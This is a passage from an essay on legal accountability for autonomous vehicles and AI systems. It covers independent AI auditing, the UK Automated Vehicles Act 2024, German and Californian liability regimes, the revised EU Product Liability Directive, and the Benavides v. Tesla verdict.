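In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), its premise is that AI companies should not evaluate their own work. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* explains that AVERI aims to help set auditing standards and establish independent auditing. It does not carry out audits itself, so it has no clients to please, but others still have to do the audits and find the money for them.

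*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders with deep and secure access to confidential information verify the leading developers' claims about safety and security, and assess their systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal includes a scale of assurance levels, and auditors need more access to offer more confidence. According to *Frontier AI auditing*, a summary of the proposal, the first level is recommended as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. Publishing the level would at least discourage a company from presenting a review of its paperwork as a full inspection.

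AVERI also argues for auditing the organisations that build AI models rather than one model at a time, as Brundage discussed in an April *Scaling Laws* interview (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). This makes sense when companies release new versions faster than anyone can examine them. AstraZeneca's experience suggests that auditors should also test some of the models.

The technical tools for auditing are still in development. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without exposing secrets. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' account of the meeting, describes independent auditing as only beginning to emerge.

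These efforts concentrate on safety and security, and an auditor can check a system only against the developer's claims or an existing standard. If a company has never stated when its agent should stop and ask about a patient's consent, or when its van may cross a solid line, the auditor has nothing to check those decisions against.

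## Who answers in law when a certified system causes harm?

A court has more freedom than an auditor because it can decide after a collision that the van was defective or that its maker was careless, even if nobody had written a rule about solid lines. When a machine injures someone, the law can compensate the victim, sanction the company so that its machines behave better, or punish whoever committed a crime. It can do any of these without the others.

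A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 had civil, regulatory and criminal consequences for Cruise, a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reportedly paid her several million dollars, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its driverless permits. A year later, in the criminal case, Cruise admitted sending federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors charged nobody at the company over how the car had driven.

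### A company that answers for the driving

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns these duties in advance. Every vehicle that the government authorises to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer. This company is generally responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally, and it must be reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. A public register names the company, so the motorcyclist would at least know whom to ask.

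A van with nobody aboard also needs a licensed operator, which has to detect and deal with problems during the journey, such as a breakdown on a level crossing. If a traffic violation happened only because the operator failed to meet the requirements that apply to it, the government can't fine the self-driving entity or order it to take corrective action or compensate anyone. The government can still change, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. Anyone who runs a vehicle with neither a driver nor a licensed operator commits a crime, and faces up to life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

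Some vehicles will drive themselves with a person in the driving seat, whom the act calls the "user-in-charge". This person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. The immunity also covers the moments after the person takes over, if the vehicle caused the problem and the person then drives as well as a careful and competent driver would. It has limits, which UK Parliament set out in Part 2 of the act:

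- It ends if the vehicle asks the person to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out.
- It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the person walks away from the vehicle.
- It doesn't cover people who tamper with a vehicle to make it drive itself where it shouldn't.
- It doesn't excuse being drunk or unqualified, or switching on the system when the vehicle is obviously in a dangerous state.

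The immunity protects people from being blamed for driving they did not do. It would not have protected the safety driver in Tempe, because under the act a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it. Anyone claiming the immunity must also prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, which would be difficult without the vehicle's records.

Most of the act is not yet in force, and London's first commercial robotaxis still have a human driver. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in them on 3 September 2026. Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel and remains legally responsible even while the software drives (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). A permit scheme for driverless services had opened in May, but no operator in London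 had completed its first stage.

### A traffic offence without a state of mind

Under the 2024 act, a self-driving vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" when it does something that would be an offence if a person were in control. Software has no guilty mind to examine, so the act requires the authorities to assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's mental state. This excludes offences that require intention or knowledge, but not careless driving, which means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver, whatever the driver was thinking. Investigators concluded that a human driver who swerved as the van did would have been at fault, so the swerve would probably count as an infraction.

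The government could then order the company to prevent similar infractions, fine it, or restrict, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. It could also issue a redress notice, which requires the company to put right or compensate for what road users have suffered, including "inconvenience or annoyance". An uninjured cyclist who had to brake hard because a van broke the rules might benefit from such a notice.

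A human driver who causes serious injury by careless driving can go to prison for up to two years. The UK government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* says that companies will mostly face civil measures instead, because criminal cases can be slow, expensive and uncertain, and the regulator wants companies to learn from incidents. The regulator plans to try advice and warnings first, and to choose any sanction according to the severity of the incident, its cause and the company's record. The government has not yet set the maximum fine. One option is a percentage of turnover, as in the gas industry, where the limit is 10%.

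This is a sensible way to improve driving, because one compliance notice could correct ten thousand vans, whereas jailing a driver corrects at most one. But the motorcyclist may see only a company paying a bill. That does little to close Danaher's retribution gap, because it won't satisfy people who want someone to suffer for a serious wrong.

The act's harshest penalties are for dishonesty. A company commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds information it has a duty to provide. The maximum sentence is five years, or 14 if the truth would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consented to the original offence are also guilty.

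The government may also require a company to nominate an individual who agrees to be responsible for the information it reports. If the company lies, that person is also guilty unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. Their role is narrower than that of the executive who volunteers to answer for the vans, because it covers what the company reports and not how its vehicles drive.

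Suppose the van's maker had seen in simulation that its vans swerved towards oncoming motorcycles, and told the government that they did not. Its staff could face prison. If it had never run the simulation, it would have had no such result to conceal. The offence could therefore discourage companies from testing for dangerous behaviour, unless the authority specifies which situations they must test.

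### Who pays the motorcyclist?

Victims in Britain can be compensated even if no offence is found. Shoosmiths notes that a 2018 act had already confirmed insurers' role in compensating victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. The insurer pays when a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The motorcyclist would not have to prove that the software was defective. The government is considering making companies keep the relevant data for 39 months, which covers the three years allowed for an injury claim and three months to retrieve the records.

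German law places liability first on the keeper (*Halter*), the person or company that runs the vehicle for its own purposes. The keeper must compensate anyone the vehicle injures, even if nobody was careless, except in cases of force majeure. For automated driving, legislators doubled the limit on this liability to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries. The technical supervisor, who can approve manoeuvres remotely, is liable only if the claimant proves carelessness, whereas the law presumes that a human driver was at fault unless the driver shows otherwise. The keeper must take out insurance that also covers the supervisor.

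The manufacturer is liable if the vehicle was defective. In practice, the keeper's insurer will often pay the victim first and decide later whether to pursue the manufacturer. This helps the motorcyclist, who gets the money without having to argue about software, and the insurer can better afford experts. But the insurer may decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the cost, and then the motorcyclist may never learn why the van swerved.

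Germany has a larger gap in punishment. Its criminal law applies only to human beings, although authorities can fine companies. A prosecutor would have to find an engineer or manager whose own negligence caused the injury, which is difficult when many people each contributed a little.

### California's notices of noncompliance

California's driverless cars were long exempt from traffic tickets, KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees one break a traffic rule has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. A DMV spokesperson quoted in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* said the notice goes to the manufacturer because it is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour.

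The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes how a notice of noncompliance is delivered and reported. The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leave it in the vehicle with the registration papers. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer thought the driving could have injured someone and asked for a priority review. A company that misses the deadline may lose its permit.

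The notice carries no fine, according to Wheelfront, a motoring site. But a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly trouble a large company, whereas a restricted permit would. The California DMV can limit a fleet's size, speed, location or operation in bad weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). When it barred Waymo from freeways in November, it called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A more basic weakness of the notices is that an officer has to see the violation. They also don't help an injured person, who must still bring an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product.

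| | Britain, once the 2024 act is fully in force | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compensates the victim | The vehicle's insurer | The keeper, usually through an insurer | Whoever the victim can show was negligent or supplied a defective product |
| Who faces sanctions for bad driving | The self-driving entity or the licensed operator | The manufacturer or keeper, through their permits | The manufacturer, through its permit |
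| Who risks prosecution | Mainly companies and managers who mislead the government about safety | Individuals whose negligence caused the injury | Anyone who breaks the ordinary criminal law |

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Vans sold earlier generally remain under the 1985 directive. To claim from a manufacturer under either directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive states that software is a product, so the motorcyclist could claim from the firm that supplied the driving software as well as from the van's maker. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

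Under the old directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The revision also removes this defence if the defect came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If an overnight update made the vans cross solid lines too readily, the maker would be liable as though it had sold them that way.

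A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that one was likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

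These rules partly settle what should happen when a manufacturer withholds its records. But a manufacturer can only disclose evidence it has. If the van never recorded which manoeuvres it compared, the manufacturer has not withheld that evidence, and the motorcyclist would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

It is less clear when a bad moral choice counts as a defect. The main test is whether the product provides the safety people are entitled to expect. Motorcyclists can surely expect a van not to swerve into them when it could have braked. If there had been no room to brake, the cyclist and the motorcyclist could each have claimed to be entitled to safety, but the van could not have protected both. Whichever of them it hit might have had an argument for compensation, and the maker could not have avoided the claim by choosing differently.

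The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover someone a hiring system unfairly rejects. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped people bring fault-based claims by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People the directive doesn't cover now depend on national law and on discrimination and data protection rules.

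### Does approval protect the manufacturer?

Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer's argument that a court should not condemn a design approved by an authority works only if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. No rule required the van to swerve, so its certificate would not be a defence by itself. Burton and colleagues made a similar point about product claims in English law. Britain's 2024 act also lets the government sanction a company when an authorised vehicle commits an infraction.

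In American law, whether certification protects a manufacturer from liability depends on the industry. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, meeting a federal standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability at common law. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court let a pilot's widow pursue a claim about the design of an aircraft engine that the FAA had certified. Federal approval can, however, protect the makers of medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery, and the Supreme Court ruled that the device's federal approval blocked his claims under state law. The ruling applies only to devices that have gone through the most rigorous form of approval.

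The court's reasoning in *Riegel* also fits the vans. A regulator weighs a device's benefits against its dangers, but a jury sees only the patient it injured, not the patients it helped. A jury in a case about the vans would likewise not see the cyclists spared by earlier swerves. That is a good reason to respect an approval if the authority weighed the two kinds of rider against each other. The reasoning doesn't apply if the authority never asked about solid lines, because the jury would then be the first to consider the question.

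Claims against the authority itself are harder to win. In 1973 a fire on a Varig airliner near Paris killed more than 120 people, and the victims' families and the airline blamed US officials for certifying the aircraft. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that they could not sue over the government's decision to rely on spot checks, because how closely to inspect was a policy choice. English courts have ruled both ways on whether inspectors owe a duty of care. The House of Lords held in 1995 that a society which inspects ships owed no such duty to the owners of lost cargo. Three years later the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who passed a home-built aircraft as airworthy owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in it.

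The aircraft case helps the motorcyclist because both involve physical injury. But a minister who approves a whole type of vehicle is closer to making policy than an inspector who checks one aeroplane, and judges are reluctant to interfere with policy. Private testing companies have less protection. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found the German company TÜV Rheinland negligent in certifying a firm that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

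### Dividing the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

American juries can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

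In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami valued the harm at about $129 million and found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, for a total of $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

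The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects specifically to the punitive award, because the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because a company can behave very badly and still have caused only a third of the harm. Whether Tesla deserves punishment for its conduct is a separate question for the court. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability and restrict punitive damages died in committee in March, Electrek reports, but its supporters can introduce it again.

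The verdict is a poor guide to what would happen with a certified driving system. Autopilot is a driver assistance system that steers and controls the speed, and no authority had found that it could drive safely without supervision. The driver has to watch the road throughout, so the jury could assign two thirds of the blame to McGee. With the van, a jury would have to divide all the blame among companies, and might also hear that an authority had approved the design.

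Marketing can blur this distinction by encouraging drivers to trust assistance too much. From 7 January 2027, Britain will therefore ban companies from using words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a vehicle to the public unless the government has recognised that it can drive itself, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

How a legal system divides fault also affects what victims receive. In Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own share, so a victim may not be fully compensated if the driver has no money. The EU directive holds each liable company responsible for the whole loss and lets the companies divide it among themselves. That would be much better for the motorcyclist, who may not know which of several suppliers was at fault.

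### Sharing accountability in aviation

Airline liability already works in a similar way. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must compensate passengers for injuries in an accident on an international flight, up to a fixed limit, even if it did nothing wrong. It can avoid liability above that limit by proving that it wasn't negligent. Either way, it can try to recover the money from the aircraft's manufacturer. This gives passengers one obvious defendant and leaves the companies with the technical knowledge to argue about the cause.

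In August 2025 the FAA proposed dividing duties between the operators and manufacturers of drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Responsibility would shift from an individual pilot to the operating organisation, which would appoint a supervisor for its flights. The manufacturer would have to declare that its drone met accepted standards and keep monitoring for safety problems after selling it. This suits a drone that flies itself, because the operator chooses where and when it flies and the manufacturer determines how it reacts. The two could still dispute who was responsible for an accident. If a drone followed its programming and landed on a playground, the manufacturer might blame the operator's route, and the operator might blame the manufacturer for how the drone chose its landing site. Each would need access to the other's records to show who was right.

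Clear duties make it easier to compensate people and correct the machines, but they do not make a bad design a crime. US prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA about the 737 MAX, not with designing its software badly. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, at the government's request, after Boeing agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion. The alleged crime in the Cruise case was also dishonesty with the authorities.

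### A lawful choice that most people think wrong

Suppose the van's maker had been completely honest. Its safety case stated that a van with no room to brake would swerve to spare a person ahead, even if this endangered a rider in the opposite lane. It also gave the expected number of injuries to each group, and the minister approved the vehicle. A van then follows the policy, and the motorcyclist loses a leg. Most people who hear about it are appalled, because the motorcyclist had been riding safely and had nothing to do with the danger.

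In Britain the insurer would pay. But if a careful human with no room to brake could have made the same swerve, the van committed no infraction. If it also met its other requirements, the government might have no clear ground for changing the authorisation without the company's agreement, though it could rewrite the requirements for the future.

Nobody would be punished, since the company told the truth and did what its authorisation allowed. European human rights law forbids convicting people of something that was not a crime when they did it. That rule is fair to engineers who disclosed a difficult choice and received official permission for it, because they had no warning that they might go to prison.

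Parliament could create an offence of releasing a vehicle that makes unacceptable moral choices. For the offence to be fair, Parliament would have to specify which choices are unacceptable, and so write the moral rules that approval standards have mostly left out. An authority could then use those rules to refuse approval to such a vehicle, so the offence would mainly catch companies that concealed how their vehicles choose. Those companies can already be prosecuted under Britain's 2024 act.
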